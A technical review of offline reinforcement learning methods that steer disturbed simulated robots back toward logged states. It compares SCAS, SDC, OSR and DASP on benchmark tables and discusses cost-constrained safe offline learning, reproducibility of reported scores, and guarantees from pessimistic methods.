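| CQL | 708.9 | 218.0 |
| OSR | 606.7 | 185.2 |

SCAS used the same settings for every log, while the researchers tuned SDC and OSR separately for each. If anything, this favoured SDC and OSR, the value-blind methods.

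The locomotion lead is uneven, however. The hopper's four logs account for about seven-eighths of the gap between SCAS and SDC, and its medium and random logs alone account for more than two-thirds. The two methods are level on the walker's four logs.

The medium-replay logs contain the robots' early failures, so value-awareness ought to matter there. SCAS, which is value-aware, scored 101.6 to SDC's 94.8 on the hopper, 78.1 to 78.5 on the walker and 44.0 to 45.1 on the cheetah. The hopper gain is about as large as the spread between SDC's own training runs. SDC's hopper score was already close to the expert's 100, which left little room for improvement, but its walker score left plenty of room and SCAS didn't improve on it.

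Unlike SCAS, SDC and OSR also build on CQL. Another experiment by Mao and colleagues gives a fairer comparison by adding the SCAS term to CQL. On nine locomotion logs, excluding the random grade, CQL alone totalled 678.4, and CQL with the SCAS term totalled 755.5. SDC, which is roughly CQL with a value-blind correction, totalled 697.1 on the same logs. This is decent evidence that the value-aware term earns more reward from a similar starting point, although more than half of its lead again comes from one log, the hopper's medium data.

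### Changing only the weight on value

The cleanest test varies only α, the weight that SCAS puts on value. At α = 0, value has no effect on the correction. Mao and colleagues plotted learning curves for α = 0, 5 and 10 on locomotion tasks and on four of the larger maze tasks. Performance was markedly worse at α = 0 than at α = 5. It was also worse at α = 10 than at α = 5, probably because a few records with very large weights make training noisy.

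This test rules out differences between base algorithms as an explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of value weighting on how the policy returns from unfamiliar states. SCAS adds so little noise in training that many "disturbed" states are almost identical to logged ones. The value weight therefore also affects what the policy does in familiar states, much as advantage-weighted regression does.

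A further experiment suggests that this second effect is large. SCAS still did well on most tasks when the researchers removed the separate instruction to maximise Q and trained the policy with the correction term alone. The correction term must therefore train the robots both to run and to recover, so some or all of the gain from α = 5 could come from better ordinary running.

SCAS performed better with a small amount of noise than with none, which is some evidence that practice recovering from slightly unfamiliar states helps. But because this comparison keeps the value weight fixed, it can't show whether the weight improves those recoveries.

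### Where the policies go

Mao and colleagues also mapped the states that trained policies visit. They took 50,000 states from the cheetah's medium-expert log and 50,000 from each of three policies, then plotted them with t-SNE, which places similar states near one another in two dimensions. They coloured each state by its value under a policy trained by trial and error in the simulator. A low value means that even a good controller earns little reward from that state, which is closer to "unsafe" than a low value under a poor policy would be.

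CQL and TD3+BC, a method that combines ordinary value maximisation with imitation of the log, often reached unfamiliar states of very low value. SCAS stayed almost entirely among logged states. As its designers intended, it also rarely entered one low-value region of the log, even though that region was familiar.

The map does not include SDC or OSR, though, so it can't show that the value-aware correction is what kept SCAS out of low-value states. SCAS also maximises Q, which could explain the result on its own, because any policy that runs well will spend little time in states where running well is impossible. The low-value region need not be dangerous, since the cheetah's episodes never end in a fall.

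The same paper also tests whether the policy can come back from far outside the data. The researchers removed every record that touched one quarter of an open, rectangular maze, then started the agent inside that quarter. SCAS took 22.8 steps on average to get out and scored 571.9. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids estimating the value of actions that aren't in the log, took 37.7 steps and scored 335.0. This is good evidence that state correction helps. It doesn't test the choice between good and bad destinations, because none of the comparison methods uses value-blind state correction and the open maze has no dangerous place to return to.

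### Logs that are mostly random

If value-blind correction steers robots towards the most common states in the log, it should do badly on logs full of poor behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tested SDC on such logs in 2022, before SCAS existed. They compared it with CQL on million-step datasets that mixed expert and random data in different proportions.

| Share of random data | Cheetah: CQL / SDC | Walker: CQL / SDC | Hopper: CQL / SDC |
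|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.8 / 88.4 | 88.3 / 88.8 | 111.2 / 112.8 |
| 60% | 44.5 / 90.9 | 81.5 / 65.9 | 111.0 / 111.6 |
| 70% | 46.7 / 85.2 | 48.3 / 85.5 | 110.4 / 112.0 |
| 80% | 42.6 / 88.4 | 50.5 / 49.8 | 110.8 / 112.3 |
| 90% | 34.7 / 70.2 | 17.6 / 26.8 | 102.2 / 108.5 |

SDC scored higher in 13 of the 15 mixtures, with a large lead on the cheetah. With 90% random data, it scored about twice as much as CQL. The clear exception is the walker at 60% random data, where SDC lost by almost 16 points. That loss is hard to interpret because SDC's score recovered to 85.5 when the data got worse. Each figure averages four training runs, which is probably too few for the walker, given swings this large.

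These results show that a large amount of bad data does not by itself ruin the method, which counts against a simple version of the worry about value-blind correction.

The likely reason is that SDC's target depends on what followed nearby states, and the random and expert policies mostly visit different states. The random policy never gets the cheetah to a full gallop, so nearly all the records similar to a galloping state come from the expert. The targets there are good even when nine-tenths of the log is random. The two kinds of data overlap mainly around the starting postures.

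In the invented robot log, by contrast, the good and bad continuations begin from the same posture. The random-expert mixtures contain few cases like that, so they are a weak test of the problem SCAS is meant to solve.

Jiang and colleagues used the same kind of mixture to test OSR and, later, DASP. As the share of random data rose, OSR's performance fell less than that of SDC or CQL on most tasks. They reported that DASP scored higher than both OSR and SDC on all three robots. DASP came after SCAS, but they did not include SCAS in this test, so it is unknown whether value-awareness would have helped.

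### A value-blind method with higher scores

DASP outscores SCAS on locomotion even though DASP's correction ignores value. Across the 15 locomotion logs, which here include the expert grade, DASP averages 89.0 and SCAS 76.3. On the six mazes they are practically tied, with DASP at 68.6 and SCAS at 68.5.

DASP's 12.7-point lead over SCAS on locomotion doesn't by itself show that value-aware correction is unnecessary, because using more value networks can also raise scores substantially. EDAC, which appears in the same table, has no state correction but averages 82.9, also well above SCAS. It trains many value networks and lowers an action's estimated value when they disagree. OSR averaged 76.7 in its original form and 86.2 with ten value networks, a gain of 9.5 points with the same state-correction method.

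How a method estimates value can therefore matter as much as where it sends the robot after a disturbance. DASP's lead also comes almost entirely from the cheetah and the walker. On the hopper, whose medium-replay log contains more than a thousand early stops, the lead averages about 3.5 points.

### Pushed robots

Ordinary benchmark episodes may contain few large disturbances, so several groups deliberately pushed the robots out of familiar states. In the OSR experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained policies on medium-expert logs and simulated a push by inserting 5, 10 or 20 steps of random actions. The table shows the percentage of its normal score that each policy lost after 20 random steps.

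| Robot | CQL | SDC | OSR | OSR-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 32.5% | 17.8% | 3.2% | 19.5% |
| Walker | 47.3% | 9.2% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| Hopper | 51.0% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 6.7% |

Every correction method lost less performance than CQL on every robot. Because all of them build on CQL, this is the strongest evidence in this literature that value-blind correction works for recovering from a disturbance. But the medium-expert logs came from competent policies, so most familiar states were probably good places to return to.

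Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with medium logs, comparing DASP with the ten-network version of OSR and again leaving out SCAS. After the longest push, DASP scored higher on the cheetah (54.6 to 50.8), OSR scored higher on the hopper (94.7 to 89.5), and their scores on the walker were almost equal. Relative to their unpushed scores, DASP lost 22%, 18% and 18% on the cheetah, hopper and walker, and OSR lost 24%, 10% and 13%. (The paper reports smaller losses for DASP, but they don't match its table of unpushed scores.) So DASP, which can return to any dense region, was not clearly more robust than OSR, which aims for particular next states.

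Only Mao and colleagues compared a value-aware method with a value-blind one after a disturbance. They added much stronger noise to the robots' actions for a varying number of steps. SCAS scored higher than SDC, CQL and TD3+BC at each level of disturbance, and its score fell less as the disturbance grew. This supports value-aware correction, but SCAS and SDC differ in more than their targets. Running SCAS at α = 0 under the same disturbances would have shown whether the difference in targets explains the result.

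### The same method with different scores

Scores for the same method can differ enough between papers to reverse the ranking. On the 12 locomotion logs in the SCAS comparison, OSR's original scores add up to 830.1, slightly above SCAS's total. When Mao and colleagues ran OSR's official code with the tuning specified in the OSR paper, the total was 606.7, far below SCAS's. On the hopper's medium-replay log, OSR scored 96.7 in one paper and 42.1 in the other.

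SDC's totals look much more consistent, at 725.9 in the original paper and 714.6 in the rerun. But this agreement is partly an accident, because large differences on individual logs cancel out. Two of them matter here:

| Medium-replay log | CQL: SDC paper / SCAS paper | SDC: SDC paper / SCAS paper |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 48.6 / 88.7 | 48.2 / 94.8 |
| Walker | 26.7 / 81.8 | 30.3 / 78.5 |

CQL's scores rose about as much as SDC's, so both increases probably came from a different version of the logs or simulator, or a better implementation of CQL, rather than from state correction.

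This weakens earlier evidence against value-blind correction. Jiang and colleagues reported that C-CQL outperformed SDC, but most of that lead came from these two logs. Plain CQL scored as poorly as SDC in the same table, and SDC's newer scores remove most of the gap.

The DASP table has a related problem. It compares an older hopper score for SDC (48.2) with a newer one for CQL (88.7), which makes SDC appear to perform about half as well as CQL. In each of the earlier papers, SDC scores close to CQL or higher.

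Such problems are common in the field. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) note in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* that researchers sometimes copy results between papers that used different versions of an environment. In their own study of ten algorithms and 114 datasets, careful tuning often changed the ranking of algorithms, and subsets of tasks about as large as an established benchmark could produce conflicting rankings.

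*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) points out that many researchers choose an offline method's settings by running trained policies in the test simulator, and that some do this far more than others. Part of a higher score may therefore reflect more tuning. For example, choosing the better of only two values of λ for each log raised SCAS's total score on nine locomotion logs from 764.9 to 806.6.

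Jackson and colleagues propose fixing the range of settings for each method and reporting performance after a stated number of trial episodes. This would keep any method from gaining an advantage through unreported tuning.

### What a score hides

Even with perfectly comparable scores, return would be a poor substitute for a count of falls. Suppose that an expert hopper earns the same reward on each of 1,000 steps and that a random policy earns nothing. Three very different policies would then get the same score:

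| Policy | Episodes that end in a fall | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at expert speed and always falls after 900 steps | 100% | 90 |
| Falls at once in one episode out of ten, otherwise matches the expert | 10% | 90 |
| Never falls but earns 10% less per step | 0% | 90 |

A policy that always falls after 950 steps would score 95 and beat all three.

Low scores can also mislead, because a policy that scores poorly may still be safe. On the hopper's random log, SCAS scored 31.4 and SDC 3.1. The hopper earns a bonus for every step it stays upright, so a robot that stood still for the whole episode would get a modest score. SCAS's score varied by only 0.1 between runs, which would fit a robot that had learned to stand and do little else. If so, SCAS's policy is one of the safest in the comparison, even though it scored only about a third as high as the expert.

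Almost half of DASP's lead over SCAS comes from the cheetah results, where the return can't reflect falls that end an episode. A maze score mostly measures how often the robot reaches the goal, and a robot that wanders harmlessly until time runs out scores zero, just like one that tips over.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends that offline projects also report dataset coverage and deployment safety checks, since reward alone is not sufficient. None of the benchmark tables for SDC, OSR, DASP or SCAS includes a fall rate. (Other benchmarks record harm as a separate cost.)

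Value-blind methods such as SDC still maximise estimated value outside the correction term. If SDC does well on a poor log, that part of its training may have kept the robot away from bad states before the correction could steer it towards them. Comparing SCAS with SDC therefore measures the effect of adding value to the correction when the rest of the policy's training already uses it.

### What a decisive test would measure

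A better experiment would use the same base algorithm, dataset version and tuning budget throughout and change only the target of the correction. It would compare no correction with correction toward the next logged state, any state where the data is dense, and the next logged state weighted by value. To keep the value weighting from also improving performance before a push, researchers could train one shared policy for normal operation and a separate recovery policy for each version, which would take over only after a push.

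The logs would have to include good and bad continuations from the same postures. Researchers could build such logs in a simulator by saving a posture, continuing from it many times with different controllers, and varying the share of falls they keep. If the worry about value-blind correction is right, SDC's fall rate should rise with that share, and SCAS's should rise more slowly.

Every policy would then face the same pushes from the same saved states. The main result would be the share of robots that fall within, say, 200 steps. Distinguishing a 10% fall rate from a 5% rate takes roughly 430 episodes per policy at conventional error rates. Mao and colleagues averaged each locomotion score over 50 episodes. Even if none had ended in a fall, the true rate could have been almost 6%.

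A robot can fall because it never returned to a logged state or because it returned to a bad one, and fall rates alone don't distinguish these cases. Researchers can tell them apart in a simulator by saving the familiar state a robot returns to and restarting from it with their best controller. If the robot stays upright, the state was safe, and the original fall came from what the policy did next. If the robot falls every time, the fall was probably unavoidable from that state, though a better controller might have prevented it.

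The most important measure is the share of returns that end in such unrecoverable states. If SCAS had fewer falls than SDC but the same share of unrecoverable returns, its advantage would come from better control after the return rather than from returning to better states.

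## Why can a high-value logged state still be unsafe?

SCAS steers a disturbed robot towards the logged states with the highest estimated value. Many unsafe states have low value, but a state it steers towards can still be unsafe if the log contains only bad next states, the reward leaves out the harm, discounting reduces a distant failure's effect on the value to almost nothing, or the value estimate is wrong.

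### The best of a bad set

In the invented robot log, the posture s sometimes led to a steady walk. Suppose instead that all 100 episodes went from s into a stumble: 60 into E (value 0.1) and 40 into a worse stumble (value 0.05). SCAS raises E's share of the target from 60% to 66% at α = 5, and towards 100% as α becomes very large. The target contains only stumbles at every α, because s never led to a steady walk, even if the log records one elsewhere.

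The practical training weights don't help much either. They are 1.11 for E and 0.86 for the worse stumble, so both count about as much as a step in a steady walk, which has a weight of 1.

Only the other part of SCAS's objective, which maximises Q, can move the policy elsewhere. It may favour an untried action that leads from s to a steady walk. But the Q-value of an untried action is a guess, and the correction term discourages such actions. When Mao and colleagues trained a version without that term, its value estimates diverged early. A designer therefore can't solve the problem just by removing the correction term.

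A supporter of SCAS could reply that the robot can still recover from E. E's value of 0.1 reflects the six recoveries among the 60 episodes that reached it, and a value-aware correction favours those recoveries over the 54 falls. This reply holds if a different action caused the recoveries. The first gap matters most when the log contains only bad options for several steps in a row, or when the first bad step is already a dead end.

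Results on NeoRL, a benchmark whose logs come from cautious policies and cover a narrow range of behaviour, are weak evidence that SCAS needs good options in its data. SCAS had a higher total score than CQL on the three logs from high-quality policies (252.1 to 229.3), but a lower one on the three from low-quality policies (85.6 to 98.9). These scores measure reward rather than safety, and CQL was tuned separately for each log while SCAS was not.

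### When the reward leaves out the harm

Many tasks record harm separately from reward. A constrained decision problem (formally, a constrained Markov decision process) asks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its expected cost within a limit B:

maximise E[ r₀ + r₁ + … ], subject to E[ c₀ + c₁ + … ] ≤ B

The value in SCAS sums only rewards, so a safety cost affects the direction of the correction only if the designer has included it in the rewards.

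*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, a collection of logs for such problems. It covers 38 simulated tasks, from robot control to driving, with more than 75,000 episodes. Its format resembles D4RL's, but every record also has a cost. The researchers trained policies under different cost limits to get both cautious and reckless behaviour. They then thinned out episodes with similar total reward and cost, so how often a behaviour appears in DSRL depends partly on this filtering.

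In DSRL's Circle tasks, a robot earns reward for moving fast along a circle and incurs a cost when it crosses either of two boundaries. The path with the highest reward runs partly outside the boundaries. Suppose that half the logged episodes follow the circle across a boundary and have a value of 1.0, while the other half leave the circle to stay inside the boundaries and have a value of 0.7. At α = 5, SCAS puts 82% of its target's weight on crossing the boundary.

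Reward may also barely distinguish safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) trained one policy to imitate the whole DSRL log for a four-legged robot with a speed limit, and another to imitate only the episodes within the cost limit. The policies earned nearly the same reward, 2,876 and 2,871, but their costs were 175 and 6, against a limit of 20. A correction that ranked states by reward alone would barely have favoured the safe behaviour.

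### Tempting logs

*OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) studies logs in which this problem is severe. The paper calls a policy "tempting" if it earns more expected reward than the best policy within the cost limit. Such a policy must exceed the limit, because no policy within it can earn more than the best one. Tempting logs come from these policies, and the ones used in the paper's experiments contain few safe episodes.

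The researchers tested nine methods on six tempting logs, with a ball, a car and a drone each doing two tasks. The results below include plain imitation and four methods that use the recorded costs:

- BCQ-Lag keeps the policy near logged actions and adds an adjustable penalty for cost.
- CDT is a sequence model that takes a desired reward and cost as inputs.
- FISOR first estimates from which states the robot can still avoid violations.
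- OASIS generates new training data.

| Method | Logs on which it exceeded the limit | Mean cost (limit = 1) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 6 of 6 | 2.7 | 0.71 |
| BCQ-Lag | 6 of 6 | 3.2 | 0.78 |
| CDT | 5 of 6 | 2.4 | 0.63 |
| FISOR | 1 of 6 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| OASIS | 0 of 6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

BCQ-Lag used the cost data and still averaged a higher cost than plain imitation. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the part of its objective that keeps the policy close to the logged behaviour, most of which is unsafe. State correction might have the same problem, because it also pulls the policy towards the logged data. This is an inference, since the experiments did not include the state-correction methods SDC, OSR, DASP or SCAS.

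OASIS trains a diffusion model on short stretches of logged states, together with their total reward and cost, then uses it to generate new stretches, aiming for low cost and high reward. An inverse dynamics model, like the one in OSR, fills in the actions, and two further models estimate the reward and cost of each step. BCQ-Lag exceeded the cost limit when trained on each of the six original logs but stayed within it when trained on each of the six generated ones, which is strong evidence that the original data caused much of the problem.

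Yao and colleagues also tried giving safer, better-rewarded episodes more weight. This worked when the log covered the full range of behaviour but not on a tempting log, where the necessary episodes were missing. SCAS has the same limitation, since it can reweight logged next states but can't create new ones. OASIS can, although its models learn from the same log and may be wrong about behaviour the log barely contains. Its mean cost was also close to the limit on some tasks. On the car's Circle task, it was 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.59 over three runs, so at least one run probably exceeded the limit.

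Newer results come from the ordinary DSRL logs, which contain more safe episodes. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, compared methods on 26 tasks with stricter limits. Plain imitation exceeded the limit on all 26 tasks, BCQ-Lag on 25 and CDT on 16. Only FISOR and the paper's own method, FOCAL, stayed within the limit on every task. Both learn a safety value separately from the reward value.

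However, FISOR's perfect record depends on the choice of tasks. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares more tasks and reports that FISOR is safe on 27 and the paper's own method, SDGD, on 36. It also reports FISOR's cost at more than 11 times the limit on a car-circling task that the other comparison leaves out. "Safe" here refers only to average cost, so some episodes may still exceed the limit.

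### Would a large penalty for failure be enough?

A designer can narrow the second gap by subtracting a large penalty from the reward whenever the robot fails. The D4RL hopper already has a similar penalty, because a fall ends the episode and the robot loses all later reward. An accurate value estimate is therefore low just before an unavoidable fall. This approach works well where failures are easy to define and appear in the log.

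Someone still has to identify the harm, and in practice supervisors often give only a stop signal at the first unsafe step, according to Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*. The log then shows when the robot had to stop but not which earlier steps created the danger. In principle, value estimation can pass a penalty at the stop back to those steps. But in experiments on driving and robotic manipulation, Gelo and colleagues got substantially fewer violations by first spreading the signal over the earlier steps.

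A policy that maximises reward will also risk a penalty when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. Suppose a shortcut earns 2 extra points but has a 1% chance of causing a crash, which loses 100 points. The expected loss is 1 point, so the policy takes the shortcut. A larger penalty would prevent this, but the designer can't tell from the penalty alone how often the trained robot will crash. In a constrained problem, the designer sets a limit on how often the robot may crash, and the training program can adjust the penalty to meet it.

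### Discounting and distant failure

Even a well-chosen penalty counts for less the further away the failure is. SCAS uses a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so a penalty 200 steps away counts for 13% of its full size, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1%.

Suppose a steady gait earns 1 point per step forever, for a discounted value of 100. A faster gait earns 1.2 points per step but slowly overheats a motor until the robot falls. If the fall comes after 200 steps, the faster gait is worth 103.9 before any penalty for falling, and a penalty of 30 is enough to make the steady gait better. If the fall comes after 500 steps, the faster gait is worth 119.2, and the penalty has to be about 2,900 to make the steady gait better.

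Discounting doesn't always lead to disaster, because the penalty counts for more as the fall gets closer. The robot can switch gaits later if the motor can still cool down in time. The problem arises when failure becomes unavoidable long before it happens. A toppling robot may hit the ground within 20 steps, and at that distance a penalty keeps 82% of its weight, so this gap is small for most falls. It is larger for slow damage, such as wear in a machine or organ failure in a patient. (DeD, the method for finding medical dead-ends, avoids the problem by using a discount factor of 1.)

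Keswani and colleagues replace the discounted sum with the worst future violation. They assign each state a number h, which is −1 if the state has no cost and 25 if it has one. The safety value is then the lowest maximum of h that any policy can achieve from that state onwards:

V_h(s) = min over policies of max( h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … ), starting from state s

If V_h is zero or less, some policy can avoid every future violation. A violation counts in full however far away it is.

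The learned version brings some discounting back, however. Its training target for a logged step from s to s′ is:

(1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max( h(s), V_h(s′) )

If a violation is unavoidable exactly n steps ahead, repeating this update gives V_h = 26γⁿ − 1. At γ = 0.99, V_h is negative when n is more than 324, so the method would classify the state as safe despite the unavoidable violation. A γ closer to 1 raises this threshold.

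### Estimates from the same log

Suppose one posture leads to a steady walk 99% of the time and a fall 1% of the time, for a value of 0.99. Another never leads to a fall but leads to a slower walk, for a value of 0.95. SCAS gives the first posture more weight even if its value estimates are exact, because value is an average over outcomes. Modelling the distribution of outcomes, as DistDeD does for patients, can reveal the rare fall, but only if the log contains enough examples of it.

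A log often contains no falls from a dangerous posture. If a posture leads to a fall 1% of the time and the log contains 30 visits to it, there is a 74% chance that none of them ends in a fall. Choosing the state with the highest estimated value makes this problem worse. Suppose 20 postures each lead to a fall 10% of the time, and the log contains ten visits to each. At least one posture will almost certainly have no recorded falls. If the value estimates followed those counts, the correction would favour that posture over those with recorded falls, even though it is just as dangerous.

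Neural networks reduce the effect of this kind of luck by averaging over similar states, but averaging can also blur a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe states. For the braking car, 26 metres from the obstacle is safe and 24 metres is a dead-end. A network that treats the two positions as nearly the same will overestimate the value of the second.

SCAS's exponential weights can magnify such errors. Keswani and colleagues analyse this for advantage-weighted regression, whose weights have the same form. If the errors in the advantage are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average weight is too large by a factor of exp(σ²/2T²), where T is the temperature. With 1/T = 5, to match SCAS's α, a σ of 0.1 inflates the average weight by 13%, and a σ of 0.5 multiplies it by about 23. A cap on the weights, like the one in SCAS, limits this inflation but gives every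 record that reaches the cap the same weight.

Small errors in value estimates matter more when a policy must stay within a cost limit. Liu and colleagues note that minor biases in Q rarely affect performance in ordinary offline learning. In a constrained problem, underestimating future cost can remove the safety penalty altogether, while overestimating it can make the policy too conservative to perform its task. In their tests, CPQ, a method that learns a cost value, incurred about 10 and 13 times the permitted cost on two car-navigation tasks, while on driving tasks it incurred almost no cost and earned almost no reward.

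A careful supervisor can make estimates of a state's safety less accurate. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes people stopping a robot whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The log then ends with the robot still moving towards the obstacle, when its momentum would soon have caused a collision. Since no collision appears in the log, a method that learns only from recorded harm treats these states as safe. If a policy is later steered back to one of them, the robot could collide because no supervisor is there to stop it.

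To fill this gap, Xue and colleagues use a large language model to turn a written safety rule into a cost function, then simulate the missing violations with a learned dynamics model. Their method substantially reduced violations in simulated tasks. It adds information that the log lacks, which a better value estimate alone can't do.

### Adding a cost value to the correction

SCAS's target could take recorded harm into account through a second value, V_c, the expected future cost from a state. Subtracting it in the SCAS objective, with a price ν, changes the target to:

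N_c(s′|s) = N(s′|s) · exp( α[ V(s′) − νV_c(s′) ] ) / Z_c(s)

Here Z_c(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the Circle example, suppose crossing the boundary has an expected future cost of 0.5 and staying inside has none. The target probability of crossing then falls from 82% to 27% at ν = 1, and to 3% at ν = 2.

No published state-correction method seems to do this. Mao and colleagues mention safe reinforcement learning only as an area to which SCAS might extend. The closest method is *FAWAC* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which weights logged *actions* by exp((A − νA_c)/λ). A is the reward advantage, A_c is the same quantity for cost, ν is the weight on cost, and λ is a temperature. FAWAC raises ν while the expected cost is above the limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess its value. However, the derivation assumes that some policy can stay within the limit from every logged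 state. That assumption is in doubt here, and the paper acknowledges that it may not hold in practice.

A separate cost value, V_c, would address the second gap if the costs are recorded correctly. It could also reduce the third gap, because V_c can have its own discount factor. But V_c would be estimated from the same log as V, where some disasters are rare and others are missing.

The first gap would also remain. If every logged next state is a stumble, the new target still contains only stumbles. If the practical weight used the *change* in V_c, as SCAS uses the change in V, a step from one doomed state to another would still get a weight of about 1. A designer could instead remove every next state whose V_c is too high. The policy would then need a different rule for states with no target left, such as choosing the action with the smallest expected violation.

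Better cost estimates alone may not make such weights work. Haroon and Fleming found that reweighting single steps failed to produce safe policies on most tasks, even with exact safety values.

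## When does staying within the data guarantee safety?

Under some conditions, a policy that stays within its data is safe even if its designer got the reward wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) proved a result of this kind in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* and trained about 16,000 policies to study the effect behind it.

### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

Li and colleagues replaced the rewards in the D4RL logs with zeros, random values between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. The reversed rewards penalise the hopper for staying upright and moving forward.

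The table shows results for ATAC, a pessimistic method that keeps its value estimates low wherever the logged data don't support higher ones. Each cell gives the D4RL score, followed by the average episode length out of a maximum of 1,000 steps.

| Log | Logged behaviour | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44 / 457 | 85 / 808 | 94 / 1,000 | 92 / 999 | 92 / 998 |
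| Hopper, medium-replay | 15 / 197 | 102 / 1,000 | 66 / 905 | 77 / 909 | 48 / 910 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 64 / 1,000 | 92 / 1,000 | 46 / 1,000 | 45 / 1,000 | 41 / 1,000 |

On the hopper's medium log, training with any of the three wrong rewards produced a higher score than training with the true one, and the robot hardly ever fell. On the medium-replay log, the wrong rewards lowered the score, but the robot still stayed up for more than 900 steps on average. With the reversed reward, a second pessimistic method, PSPI, learned from the same log to stay up for all 1,000 steps but not to run. It scored 31, about what a hopper earns by standing still.

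The cheetah's episodes never end early, so its log has no falls to avoid. Policies trained on that log with the wrong rewards did worse than the average logged run.

The true reward still had some influence on these results, which limits what they show. The researchers chose each method's degree of pessimism by its true score in the simulator, separately for each reward. They tried at most four settings, so the influence was small, but a designer without the true reward could not have chosen a setting this way.

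The effect also depends on the method. CQL, trained with the wrong rewards on the hopper's medium-replay dataset, stayed upright for only 25 to 218 steps on average. SDC and OSR build on CQL, so they may not share ATAC's tendency to stay upright.

### Why pessimism keeps a policy in the data

Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct", but arithmetic explains it. Suppose the reversed reward gives the hopper −1 per step. At γ = 0.99, staying upright forever then has a return of −100. If a fall ended the episode, falling after 20 steps would have a return of about −18, and the best policy would be to fall as soon as possible.

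The researchers removed the recorded falls from the hopper and walker logs before training with wrong rewards. A fall therefore leads out of the data, where a pessimistic method assigns low values. ATAC's settings allow values as low as −200 for rewards of this size. If a fall leads to a value of −200, falling after 20 steps has a value of about −182, and staying upright is the better choice.

The general result uses a cost, c(s, a), which is 1 if the logging process never takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. Let r̃ be the reward in the log, right or wrong. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves this problem:

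maximise the expected discounted sum of r̃, subject to the expected discounted sum of c being 0

The method has no explicit constraint, but its low estimates outside the data have the same effect. The proof covers ATAC, PSPI and several other methods, but not CQL.

The constraint applies to all future steps, so a policy has to avoid even logged actions if they lead to states where the data ends. Behaviour cloning copies logged actions without considering where they lead. In a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid, the researchers ended every logged run that touched lava and let runs that reached the key stay there. Behaviour cloning failed, but a pessimistic planner reached the key with all three wrong rewards, because the key was the only place where it could stay within the data indefinitely.

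### Positive data bias

Staying in the data produces good behaviour only if the policies that can stay there are good. Li and colleagues call this property positive data bias. A dataset is 1/ε-positively biased for a set of rewards if, for every reward r̃ in the set, every policy π that solves the constrained problem to within δ satisfies:

V(π\*) − V(π) ≤ ε + O(δ)

V measures the *true* return here, and π\* is the best policy for it. If ε is small, a policy that stays within the data and scores well on the reward it was given can't have a true return much lower than π\*'s, even if that reward is wrong. A dataset generated entirely by an optimal policy has an infinite positive bias, because a policy can stay within it only by behaving optimally.

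A log from mediocre policies can also have a strong positive bias. In the hopper's medium log, a run's score is almost proportional to its length, because falling ends the run. The medium-replay log has a weaker bias, since it came from many policies and includes more ways to stay upright without moving forward. Wider coverage of this kind makes the result depend more on a correct reward.

The bias can also favour the wrong behaviour, and according to the paper, even the right reward may then fail to produce the right behaviour. This could happen if the log continues for hundreds of steps after robots fall.

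### The safety corollary

The safety result doesn't need positive bias. According to the paper's second corollary, a sufficiently pessimistic method trained on enough data yields a policy that visits only safe states with high probability, provided that:

- the data cover only safe states, and
- some safe policy stays within the data's support.

The conclusion no longer follows if either condition is dropped. Suppose a robot's log has two states, walking and lying on the floor. One logged action keeps the robot walking, another makes it fall, and a fallen robot stays down whatever it does. The second condition holds because a policy that always walks stays in the data, but the first fails. A policy that falls and lies still also stays in the data forever, and if the reward for speed is reversed, it earns more reward than walking.

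This is why Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls: otherwise, "the agent can stay within support by falling".

Now suppose the log contains only upright postures, but a supervisor caught the robot at the same point in every run. The robot could have saved itself there with a wide step, but no run includes one. Every logged state is safe, so the first condition holds. However, no policy can stay in the data past that point, and pessimism gives no basis for choosing the wide step over a fall.

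The guarantee is also weaker over long periods, because the theorem behind it bounds a discounted probability of having left the data. If a policy always leaves at step T, that quantity equals γᵀ. At γ = 0.99, it is only 0.007 for a policy that is certain to leave at step 500. The bound therefore constrains the policy a lot over the next hundred steps but very little over the next thousand, unless γ is closer to 1.

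### Are unsafe states easy to filter out?

The paper calls the first condition very mild and says a designer can easily meet it by filtering out unsafe states afterwards. This is fair for a simulated hopper, where the software marks each fall. In other settings, someone has to recognise the harm, and labelling every step of a long log is a lot of work, though labelling a few steps is sometimes enough.

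Dead-ends are harder to recognise than failures, but the corollary doesn't require anyone to identify them. Li and colleagues contrast their condition with the stricter one that every logged state have a safe action, so their "safe" states can include ones that have not failed yet. Once the designer removes the failures from the data, every path from a dead-end eventually leaves the data. A pessimistic method with a long enough horizon should therefore learn not to enter a dead-end.

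This is an advantage over DeD, which needs the fatal steps in its log. For a pessimistic method, the gap left by the deleted steps acts as a penalty. Discounting reduces this advantage when failure comes long after the dead-end.

Filtering the log can also hide danger, because the theorem assumes that the logged next states occur with their real probabilities. If a car takes a bend at speed ten times and crashes once, deleting the crash leaves only nine safe exits in the log. Deleting the final step of each of a robot's falls hides less, because the log still shows how often a stumble led to a steep lean from which no recorded step continues.

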